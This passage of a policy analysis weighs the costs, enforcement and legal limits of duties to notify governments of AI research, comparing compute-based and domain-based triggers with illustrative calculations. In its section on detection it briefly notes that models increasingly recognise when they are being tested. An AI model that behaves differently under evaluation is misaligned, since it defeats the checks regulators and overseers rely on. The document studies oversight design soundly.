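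The Center for Data Innovation also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which is 4,000 times the Commission's estimate for registration. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reports that an EU official called the €400,000 figure false. Even if it were right, it would include the cost of a company-wide quality management system, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of a notice.

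### One notice from a large laboratory and from a ten-person company

If 15 companies share the work, the Commerce estimate implies about 83 hours for each quarterly notice and its follow-up questions. At an assumed $150 an hour, each notice costs $12,500, or $50,000 a year. That is 0.001% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year, but 2.5% for a ten-person company that spends $2 million, where one employee would also lose about eight working weeks a year.

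The proposal would not have covered a typical ten-person company, because it cannot afford enough chips to reach the threshold. The calculation shows what could happen if legislators lowered the threshold and kept the same questionnaire. The EU's €100 form, by contrast, would cost 0.005% of a €2 million budget.

Small companies may also pay more for the same notice. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that large companies already employ people to follow new regulations, while small ones often have to hire outside lawyers. Small companies also spread these costs over fewer sales. The study's estimates exclude legal fees because they vary so much. If the ten-person company bought ten hours of advice at €300 an hour to find out whether it had to register, it would pay €3,000, or 30 times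 the official cost of registering.

Notification should cost far less than the heavier duties for which Renda and colleagues give figures. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU's data protection law cost €330 to €495 per employee, and one expert's estimate that an organisation of 100 people would pay €80,000 to €160,000 to set up a quality management system. They thought the cost of a quality management system might keep new companies out of high-risk AI, but they warned against overstating the effect and expected small companies' disadvantage to shrink with time.

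For a large laboratory, the paperwork may matter less than the risk of a leak. If a leaked training plan would cost it $50 million in lost advantage, and the chance of a leak is one in 1,000 each year, the expected annual loss is $50,000, as much as a year of notices costs. The Commerce proposal promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the President decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. A company that still expected leaks might have answered as vaguely as it could.

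### French firms with 49 employees

Researchers do not appear to have measured how a duty to report AI research affects innovation. Some of the best causal evidence about regulation in general comes from French labour law. A French firm that reached 50 employees had to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and meet several other obligations. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, investigated whether firms innovated less to stay below 50 employees.

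The economists combined tax, trade and patent records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. Larger firms were generally more likely to have patents, but the share with patents dropped among firms just below 50 employees. Those firms might have differed from others in other ways, so the economists also looked for an outside event that should make any firm innovate more.

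"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" measures how French firms responded to sudden growth in their export markets. If Chinese demand for cars rises, for example, a French firm that already sells car parts in China has a new reason to invest in research. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents roughly two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees, just below the 50 at which additional labour rules apply, responded significantly less. Because the firms did not cause the growth in demand, this is good evidence that the approaching rules discouraged them from innovating.

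To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treated the rules as a tax τ on the profits of firms above the threshold. In their model, innovation rises with firm size, and the tax makes that slope flatter by the factor

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where η describes how steeply research costs rise when a firm tries to innovate faster. With η = 1.5, a value from earlier research, the factor is (1 − τ)². The measured slope above the threshold was 0.949 times the slope below it, which gives τ ≈ 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size reduces total innovation by 5.7% and lowers France's yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

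These totals are much less certain than the drop just below 50 employees. The difference between the two slopes is smaller than the standard error of one of them. When the economists allowed for this uncertainty, the middle half of their results ranged from a loss of about 1% to about 10.5%. Changing η to 1.3 gave a loss of 9.2%, and changing it to 2 gave a loss of 2.9%.

The rules also affected minor innovations more than major ones. The drop below 50 employees appeared in ordinary patents but was barely visible in the 10% that later patents cited most. Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used software to measure how much each patent's text differed from earlier ones. They suggest that firms will accept the cost of crossing the threshold for a breakthrough but not for a small improvement.

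Other studies of labour law have had mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite one in which innovation rose after Spain relaxed a similar rule based on firm size, and another in which it rose after American states gave employees more protection from dismissal. A third, which compared the subsidiaries of multinational companies, found that strict employment law reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the opposite of the French result.

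### From labour law to a duty to report

The French burden was much heavier than that of filing a notice. A firm with 50 employees who each earn €40,000 would have to give its works council at least €6,000 a year, in addition to meeting all the other obligations. That is 60 times the Commission's estimate of €100 for registering a system. For a company with €1 million in profit, a €100 form is equivalent to a 0.01% tax, which would reduce its innovation by about 0.02% under the French formula.

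A long questionnaire could seriously affect a small company. If it costs $50,000 a year and the company makes $500,000 in annual profit, that is equivalent to a 10% tax, and the formula gives a reduction of 19%. Both calculations are rough, because a tax on profit reduces the reward for every further improvement, while a fixed cost mainly affects the decision to cross the threshold. Still, they suggest that the length of the form and the size of the company matter more than whether companies have to report.

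The French result may carry over best to compute thresholds, which also give companies a number to stay below. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could easily trim it to 0.99 × 10^26, but one planning 10^27 would have to give up most of its planned compute. If AI companies behave like the French firms, a compute threshold would discourage small advances that cross it but have little effect on large ones, which officials most want to hear about.

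A reporting duty based on field of application has no numerical threshold to stay below, so a company can avoid it only by choosing another field or describing its product differently. The French study did not test either response. It also covered small firms and counted patents, whereas leading AI laboratories have thousands of employees and keep many of their methods secret.

### Who bears the burden

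An innovation criterion based on compute affects very few organisations. The Commerce Department described all of the companies above its thresholds as well-resourced technology companies. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing some high-performing models. An open project may have contributors at a dozen institutions and nobody whose job is to file reports. But at 10^26 FLOP, whoever pays for the chips is most likely a large company with its own lawyers. The objection would be stronger if cheaper computing brought the threshold within reach of universities.

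A more basic objection is that an innovation criterion charges companies for being first. If only record-breaking models require a notice, the first company to reach a new level pays for one and its imitators do not. Economists often argue that companies already invest too little in research because competitors can copy the results, so this charge would make the problem worse. The argument is sound in principle, but a $12,500 notice will not change anyone's decision about a $100 million training run.

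The cost of notification could matter much more under a criterion based on new methods. Suppose a graduate student tests an idea on eight rented chips for three days, at $2 per chip per hour. The experiment costs $1,152. A notice like the one in the Commerce proposal would cost 11 times as much, and even a form that took two and a half hours would add a third to the cost of the experiment, at the same $150 an hour. Most such experiments fail, so the student would usually pay to report an idea that didn't work.

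A domain criterion burdens many more organisations, including those that do nothing new. Once the EU's rules apply, a company that ranks job applicants with a ten-year-old statistical method must register, while the developer of a radically new chess program does not have to. Universities can also be covered. The AI Act exempts most of their research, but China's ethics review includes them, and a university may have hundreds of teams that each need to know whether their field is on the list.

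*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides some evidence of how companies respond to a list of high-risk uses. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Participants described uncertainty about how to classify systems, longer development times and sceptical investors. Some spoke of avoiding high-risk products or positioning a company so that fewer rules applied to it. They also thought the burden fell disproportionately on small firms.

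These accounts are plausible, but they cannot show how common such behaviour is. Hacker and colleagues chose varied participants rather than a representative sample, and the German AI Association, which wanted lighter rules, supported the study. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so participants were partly predicting what companies would do. Their complaints also concern the whole set of duties. A company that avoids recruitment software because of the required risk management, documentation and human oversight might not avoid it if it only had to send a notice.

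### Certainty and trust as benefits

Regulation can also help innovators. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that well-designed rules become a competitive advantage because they give companies legal certainty and earn customers' trust. Its best example is aviation. In 1959 an American or Canadian passenger had a one in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the risk has since fallen to about one in 29 million as safety rules became stricter. If the risk were still at its 1959 level, few people would fly so casually and the industry would be much smaller.

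The example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from regulation, because engines, navigation and training improved too. The rules that Eguiluz and colleagues credit are mostly safety standards, which require far more than notification. They also use "innovation" to mean responsible innovation, so part of their conclusion is true by definition. A start-up that wants to know whether a rule will delay its product needs an answer about innovation in the ordinary sense.

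For a notification duty, the argument about certainty is stronger than the one about trust. Customers will not trust a product more because of a confidential notice they never see. But a company knows what it must report if the trigger is clear, and one national form can be cheaper than several different state forms. If the trigger is vague, companies pay for legal advice and are still unsure. A notification system could also copy a benefit of the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision. A company that consults officials early can learn how they interpret the rules before it has spent much money.

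### Measuring usefulness as well as burden

Official estimates usually count only the costs of complying. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that such estimates miss effects on small firms, consumer trust and market uncertainty. For a notification duty, they also miss what officials learn from the notifications.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators have to measure both the benefits and the burdens of what they require. EU law requires a measure to be suitable (it achieves its aim to at least some minimum degree), necessary (no equally effective measure burdens people less) and balanced (the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit). The paper is about tests of AI models, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody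 yet has a reliable method for comparing how much different tests reveal with how much they cost. Some contributors work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

One set of three tests measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest test shows the model which piece of code contains the flaw. A model that fails this test is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it could carry one out. The other two tests are more realistic and more expensive. A regulator could therefore require the cheapest test first, and the others only for models that pass it.

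The same approach would suit notices. Suppose 1,000 companies each spend 2.5 hours on a short notice giving the field, dates and compute, and officials then send an 80-hour questionnaire to the 20 whose answers worry them. The companies spend 4,100 hours in all, compared with 80,000 if all of them had to complete the questionnaire. The Commerce proposal had a short first stage, but officials would then have sent questions to every company that reported a relevant activity. This hardly mattered with 15 companies, but it would matter much more under a domain criterion.

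Mougan and colleagues add that regulators should weigh a burden against the provider's size and consider how much of the difficulty the provider caused itself. For example, a ten-person company might fairly get a shorter form than a large laboratory. A large laboratory that kept no record of its computing use could not reasonably complain about having to reconstruct one.

The EU's requirement that providers register self-declared exemptions shows how an authority could compare cost and benefit. The Commission called the requirement unjustified because exempted systems pose no significant risk, but some providers may have wrongly exempted themselves. If 2% of the 1,485 companies did so, about 30 providers of high-risk systems would be avoiding the rules. If officials found them all, the paperwork for all the companies would have cost about €5,000 per provider found, plus the cost of staff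 time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 30 providers' systems could do and how many of the errors officials would notice.

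## Detecting unreported research and the legal limits on reporting duties

When a developer doesn't report a project, officials have no register entry to check, as they would if a provider wrongly claimed an exemption from the EU's high-risk rules. They have to learn of the project in some other way, and their chances of doing so depend largely on what triggers the duty to report.

Large training runs are hard to hide because somebody has to build the data centre, sell the chips and supply the electricity. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP keeps about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. With cooling, they draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. But an experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes eight such chips less than four days, and they draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. About half of the innovations in Barnett's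 catalogue needed no more compute than that. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Scher, first author of the draft treaty on superintelligence, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing AI research that such a treaty prohibits. Some are meant to detect secret government projects. A notification duty would mostly concern known companies, which lose little by complying, so less intrusive methods might be enough. But a ban would leave less research to monitor. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, whereas under a notification duty it would continue at full volume.

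### What officials could see from outside

Officials can see a data centre but can't tell what it is used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. They would need records from the company or its cloud provider to find out whether one training run passed 10^26 FLOP. Scher suggests that software could also classify the work from patterns in power draw and memory use. That might distinguish training from use of a finished model, but it would rarely show whether an experiment tested a new method.

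Officials get a second chance to discover a new method when its inventors test it at scale. Scher returns to the draft treaty's idea of having inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in training runs, and adds that an automated reviewer could protect the company's secrets by reporting only that it had found one. The authority would then learn that someone had failed to report a method, though perhaps years after its invention. This check requires far more access than a notification duty normally gives.

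If a new capability triggers the duty to report, officials can look for unreported work by testing models. A model that performs much better than its reported compute and methods would suggest may have come from such work. Scher warns that researchers cannot yet predict abilities well from the inputs to training, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A surprising score is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation. Officials also cannot test a model they don't know exists.

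Officials can check a declared purpose only against later use. Suppose a company says that its protein model is for making better washing powder, and two years later it licenses the model to a vaccine maker. It may have lied, or it may have found a new customer. A law could require a fresh notice whenever the purpose changes, so that officials could compare the date of the licence with the date of the notice without having to prove what the company originally intended. Officials would have nothing to compare with the notice if the company never sold the model or published anything about it.

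Automated AI research may become the hardest kind to detect from outside. AI agents can work through research ideas on relatively few chips, and anyone with the weights can copy the agents. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people, so a company could at least keep complete logs of what its agents do.

### Plans, records, signatures and witnesses

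Four of Scher's mechanisms would suit a notification duty. The first is to make selected organisations register their research plans in advance, so that the authority rather than the company decides which plans matter. If restricted work later came to light, either the authority had misclassified the plan or the company had bypassed registration, which it could hardly call an innocent mistake. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. As with every test of novelty, the weakness is that neither side can reliably predict where research will lead. Registration would also produce a notice for every project at the selected companies, so Scher suggests automating the first screening.

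Governments could also require companies to keep records, such as meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip activity, and show them to inspectors on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily than permanent inspectors in their offices, but the evidence is weaker because they produce it themselves. Inspectors can compare the records with released products, and companies could cryptographically sign each entry so that later changes would be detectable. Chip logs may be enough to enforce a compute threshold because they measure compute use directly, but they don't show whether an idea was important.

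Signed statements are even cheaper. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions should periodically declare that no restricted research is active or planned. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies certify financial reports and face criminal penalties for false certification. Under a notification duty, employees would instead declare that the company had reported everything it had to. Scher expects such statements to be useless against a highly competent adversary. They would work better against carelessness, because somebody would have to ask each division what it was doing before anyone signed.

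Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find secret projects, and considers whistleblowing one of the least open to abuse. The chance that someone speaks up rises with the number of people who know. If 200 employees know about an unreported run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. For a team of three, it is about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, since colleagues influence each other, but this is another reason why large projects are easier to find. For the same reason, whistleblowing will probably become less effective as AI agents replace human researchers.

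Witnesses need protection and perhaps a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report serious dangers and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, requires internal channels for raising concerns anonymously. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to a California Assembly analysis. Witnesses also have to recognise a violation. An engineer can see that a run passed 10^26 FLOP without a notice, but may not know whether a colleague's method was "significant" enough to report.

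### Being stopped from publishing

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the US government's power both to stop people from publishing and to make them disclose information. Stopping publication is much harder to justify. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what would happen if the government classified AI research, so that scientists needed official permission to publish some findings.

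They expect courts to treat enforcement of such a scheme as a "classic prior restraint", a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

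In 1979, the government persuaded a federal district judge to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court reviewed the decision and it does not bind other courts. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was also already well known. Mark and Scher wrote that AI had produced no comparable demonstration, so a judge might find the danger too speculative. AI systems have since broken into companies' computers, but a paper on a more efficient training method is still many steps from a catastrophe.

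Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for AI models would face an easier legal test than restrictions on classified research would. Courts may accept a licence that affects speech if the standards are clear, decisions come quickly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify each refusal.

The argument about prior restraint does not apply to a duty merely to notify, because researchers can keep working and publish regardless of what the authority thinks of the notice. A case that Mark and Scher cite lends some support to such a duty, because a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that sellers of automated trading advice register with a financial regulator. But a law that barred researchers from publishing until officials had acknowledged their notice would raise the prior restraint problem again.

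Mark and Scher's analysis of the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine does apply to notification. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. That law allows compulsory collection of information, so it supports a reporting duty better than a licensing scheme. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher still consider it too legally risky to depend on the Act, and a new statute would be safer.

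### Being made to disclose

A duty to notify makes a company say something, which courts call compelled speech. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Limitations on Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes that people often see disclosure as gentler than a ban on speech, but that the First Amendment limits it too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court may apply:

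- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It allows purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that reasonably serve a substantial interest without undue burden.

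A recent dispute about climate reporting shows how much the choice of legal scrutiny matters. On 9 November 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on two state laws. It let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court considered these figures factual, relevant to investors and free of moral judgement. It applied intermediate scrutiny, and the requirement passed.

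The same panel blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because those emissions concern other people's conduct. It also blocked the second law, which required reports on the financial risks of climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Both requirements faced strict scrutiny and probably failed it. The ruling is preliminary, and further appeals were likely.

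If courts applied this reasoning to AI, reporting training compute or a project's use of virus genomes would resemble a company reporting its own emissions. A duty to say whether a method could lead to superintelligence would be more like the forbidden climate forecast, and a duty on model developers to report their customers' fields of use would resemble the rule on suppliers' emissions.

The summaries of internal risk assessments that California already requires fall somewhere in between, because they partly report facts about the company's own records. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handled contested categories of content, such as hate speech. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A law that made developers write new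 assessments under headings the state chose would be easier to challenge in court.

The comparison is uncertain because the emissions reports counted as commercial speech partly on the ground that they helped investors, and a confidential notice of AI research helps neither investors nor customers. A company could therefore argue that strict scrutiny should apply. The government could reply that only it will read the notice, but that may not be enough. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports on online risks to children that businesses had to give only to the state's Attorney General.

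A reporting duty could survive even strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has accepted preventing terrorism as a compelling interest without proof of an imminent attack. Early warning of an AI model that could help make biological weapons might also qualify as a compelling interest. The government would then have to show that the duty was narrow enough, and a trigger that caught 400 projects to find ten would be hard to defend. Universities would have an especially strong case against such a trigger because their research is less commercial. A high compute threshold would largely exempt them.

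### Vague triggers and precise ones

A company can also object that a law is too vague to follow. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this objection to a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. The judge found that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear, but that the law followed it with a precise list of 12 topics, which did not have to be exhaustive. xAI also argued that the word "dataset" was unclear, but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

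This suggests that a duty to report "innovative" research would be less open to legal challenge if it listed the methods or results that qualify. Without a list, it would be easier to challenge than a compute threshold or a list of fields, because researchers could reasonably disagree about what it covered and officials would have wide freedom to decide whom to pursue. Courts might still uphold it, since the judge noted that they have upheld criteria with no list of factors. The decision was also preliminary, and the judge thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim later.

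xAI appealed. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Numerical thresholds would give those laws little protection if the court objected to compulsory disclosure itself.

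An agency must give reasons even for a precise rule. Courts can strike down a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence. An agency that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to justify that number and any later change to it. A major rule can need 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, it halves during those 240 days. Mark and Scher suggest that Congress exempt an AI agency from some of these steps, which would help officials keep either a threshold or a list of methods current.

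### Who may read a notice

Companies will resist a reporting duty more strongly if their notices can become public. Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents or summaries of risks from internal use. The Attorney General and the state's emergency office may share incident reports with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that both must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cyber security, public safety and national security.

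From 2027 the emergency office must also publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. If only five developers are large enough to have had a particular kind of accident, competitors may easily guess which one had it.

Confidential reporting is also less open than publication to another constitutional objection. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and xAI argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets was such a taking. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the judge was unpersuaded because xAI had not shown that high-level summaries threatened any secret. A notice describing an unpublished training method would reveal much more than such a summary, but the method would keep most of its commercial value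 as long as officials kept it secret.

### Penalties and advance rulings

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An earlier version allowed $10 million. The large laboratory for which quarterly notices cost $50,000 a year and the risk of leaks another $50,000 could save $100,000 a year by staying silent. If a notification duty had the same $1 million limit and officials had a 10% chance of detecting this, the expected penalty would also be at most $100,000. Treating each missed quarterly notice as a separate violation would raise that maximum to $400,000. The company would also risk its reputation, which may matter more.

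Regulators have almost no chance of detecting a small unreported experiment, so no reasonable fine would deter developers from failing to report one. Very large fines would mostly frighten honest researchers into reporting everything. SB 53 exempts false or misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time, and a notification law could treat failures to report in the same way. If the duty depended on a compute threshold, regulators could usually tell from a company's logs whether it had made an honest mistake. If it depended on how innovative the research was, almost any company could say that it had not thought its method important, so the exemption would make the duty very hard to enforce.

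An advance ruling, in which the authority tells researchers whether they must report a project, would remove some of that doubt. The authority would have to honour its answer even if the project later turned out to be important. A company that ignored a clear answer, or described its project falsely, would lose the good-faith defence. Rulings would also make a vague law easier to defend in court, because companies could have asked what it meant. They should remain optional, because a compulsory ruling would in effect be a licence.

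If the form is short and has no further consequences, an unsure researcher can send it in, which may take less time than asking whether to. Rulings on whether to report are worth offering mainly where a notice leads to a long questionnaire or extra duties, as it does for models the EU classes as having systemic risk. The authority could still set a deadline for its reply of, say, ten working days, after which the researcher could proceed without penalty until officials replied.

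## The two criteria applied to the same projects, alone and combined

A criterion can be easy to enforce and survive a legal challenge but still cover the wrong projects, so the table below applies one version of each criterion to six invented projects. Under the innovation criterion, developers must report a project if it will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or if they expect it to cut the compute needed for a given ability at least tenfold. Under the domain criterion, they must report projects intended for medicine, biology or cyber security.

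| Project | Innovation criterion | Domain criterion | Useful early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a general chatbot with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using published methods | Report, because of the compute | No report | Yes |
| Three researchers with eight chips find a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute | Report, if they expect so large a saving | No report | Yes |
| A hospital trains a standard program to spot pneumonia on X-rays | No report | Report, as medicine | No |
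| A small company trains a model with 10^22 FLOP to design virus shells for gene therapy | No report | Report, as biology | Yes |
| A laboratory's AI agents run thousands of small experiments on how to train its next model | No report | No report | Yes |
| A university team studies how an existing model does arithmetic | No report | No report | Rarely |

No project in the table meets both criteria, so a government that required notice only when both applied would hear of none of the four projects it wants to know about. If it required notice when either applied, it would hear of up to three of the four, plus the hospital's program. The six projects were chosen to be varied, so these proportions mean little, but the reasons for the disagreements apply more widely.

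The chatbot company's project is new only in scale. Its notice is still useful, because a larger model may gain abilities that nobody predicted. Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier* draws on workshops that two US think tanks held in 2023. It distinguishes a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented abilities or scale from a "thicker" one that includes models slightly behind. If a rival finished a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP last month, the chatbot is outside the thin frontier but probably inside the thicker one. A fixed threshold covers the chatbot with or without the rival's run.

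The compute-saving training method is the most awkward case, because if the criteria miss it, they will miss other projects later. If the method works at scale, the chatbot company could get the same abilities from a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American threshold. Officials would then receive fewer notices and might conclude that frontier development had slowed. The innovation criterion prevents this only if the three researchers realise how much compute the method will save, which they may not.

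The hospital's program and the virus model both meet the domain criterion, but only the virus model is worth a notice. Officials could prevent the false alarm about the hospital's program by replacing "medicine" and "biology" with a narrower entry such as "design of viruses or toxins". But whether a notice is a false alarm depends partly on who reads it, since a regulator of medical devices would still want to hear about the hospital's program before anyone sold it.

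The virus model would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the 2023 US order set for biological models. Toner and Fist left open how to treat narrow models like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although they thought advanced versions of such models could pose serious risks. They doubted that a single regulatory structure could cover every kind of risky model, and suggested starting with the most advanced general-purpose models.

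Both criteria miss the laboratory's AI agents, because each of their experiments is small and the work has no field of application outside AI research. Listing automated AI research as its own field would solve this, and the laboratory could then file disclosures like those Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

The university team rightly has nothing to report under either rule. It would have to report if the innovation criterion covered every new method, however small its benefit, because studies of this kind often invent techniques. Such a study might occasionally reveal a much cheaper way to train models, but a duty to report unexpected results would deal with that better than a duty to report every plan.

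### An illustrative calculation

Six projects are too few to estimate error rates, and nobody has published any for AI research, so the following figures are invented. A country has 1,000 AI projects a year, of which 20 should be reported and 980 should not. The innovation criterion catches 14 of the 20 (70%) and raises 98 false alarms (10% of the 980). The domain criterion catches 12 (60%) and raises 196 false alarms (20%).

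To combine the two criteria, we first assume that their errors are independent. The domain criterion is then equally likely to miss one of the 20 projects that matter whether or not the innovation criterion missed it, and equally likely to flag one of the other 980 by mistake whether or not the innovation criterion flagged it.

If developers must report when either criterion applies, a project escapes only if both miss it:

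- useful notices: 20 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 17.6
- false alarms: 980 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 274.4

If they must report only when both apply:

- useful notices: 20 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.4
- false alarms: 980 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 19.6

| Rule | Useful notices | Missed cases | False alarms | Notices read for each useful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation criterion alone | 14 | 6 | 98 | 8 |
| Domain criterion alone | 12 | 8 | 196 | 17 |
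| Either | 17.6 | 2.4 | 274.4 | 17 |
| Both | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 3 |

The best rule depends on how much more damage a missed case does than a false alarm. Switching from "both" to the innovation criterion alone adds 5.6 useful notices and 78.4 false alarms, or 14 false alarms per useful notice. Switching from there to "either" adds another 3.6 useful notices and 176.4 false alarms, or 49 per useful notice. With these numbers, a government should choose "both" if a missed case does less than 14 times as much damage as a false alarm, "either" if it does more than 49 times as much, and the innovation criterion alone in between. It should never use the domain criterion alone, because that catches fewer useful projects than the innovation criterion and raises twice as many false alarms. The case against the domain criterion depends entirely on the invented rates, and a well-chosen list of fields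 could reverse it.

### When the errors are correlated

Independence is unlikely in practice. A small team without a lawyer may overlook both criteria, and a company that hides the size of a project will probably also misdescribe its purpose. Such cases make the two criteria miss the same projects. The effect depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share of important projects that both criteria miss is

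0.3 × 0.4 + ρ × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6)

With ρ = 0.5, this share rises from 12% to about 23%, and the "either" rule catches 15.4 projects instead of 17.6. If the criteria are equally correlated among harmless projects, the rule's false alarms fall from 274 to 216, because more of those projects meet both criteria. Adding the domain criterion to the innovation criterion now gains only about 1.36 useful notices for 118 more false alarms, or about 87 false alarms per useful notice. The "both" rule catches 10.6 useful projects instead of 8.4, but its false alarms rise from 20 to 78.

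In the extreme case, the innovation criterion might already catch every project that the domain criterion correctly catches. The "either" rule would then correctly catch 14 projects, and including the domain criterion would add at least 98 false alarms without catching any more projects that should be reported.

Misses can also be negatively correlated, as in the table of six projects, where the domain criterion catches a small biological model far below the compute threshold. If the two criteria never missed the same project, the "either" rule would catch all 20 projects and the "both" rule would catch only six of them. A government that plans to use the "either" rule should therefore choose fields in which small projects can be dangerous, because a list that mostly covers large projects would mostly catch those the compute threshold already catches.

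Officials could try to measure the correlation by auditing projects that nobody reported. If the errors are independent, the "either" rule leaves 708 projects unreported, of which 2.4 matter on average. An audit of 100 of them would find 0.34 projects that matter on average, so most audits would find none. The authority would need several years of audits, or would have to concentrate on likely places such as laboratories that buy synthetic DNA.

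### Assessing the model first and its fields later

Since a general-purpose model has no field when its developer plans the training run, one answer is to ask about fields later. Avin (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, presents a first draft of such a scheme as a personal view. Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, was also one of the contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. The scheme itself is a flow chart, Avin's *AI Regulation*, for the very few teams with enough talent, data and computing power to build a new large model. After a check that the developer is not under sanctions, it runs as follows:

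1. Before training, the developer's plan goes into a risk category based on the model's expected capabilities. Low-risk models leave the scheme and fall under other laws. Training a very high-risk model is a crime. For a high-risk model, the developer needs permission, and must send the regulator a risk assessment that an auditor has reviewed.
2. The developer trains a minimal version for broad competence. An outside evaluator tests it, and the developer logs it with the regulator. Larger versions follow in steps, with the same tests.
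3. The developer identifies fields in which the model could be useful and plans specialised training for them. An outside auditor checks the plan, and the developer logs it too.
4. Before release, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the developer finds out what members of the public think of the benefits and risks.

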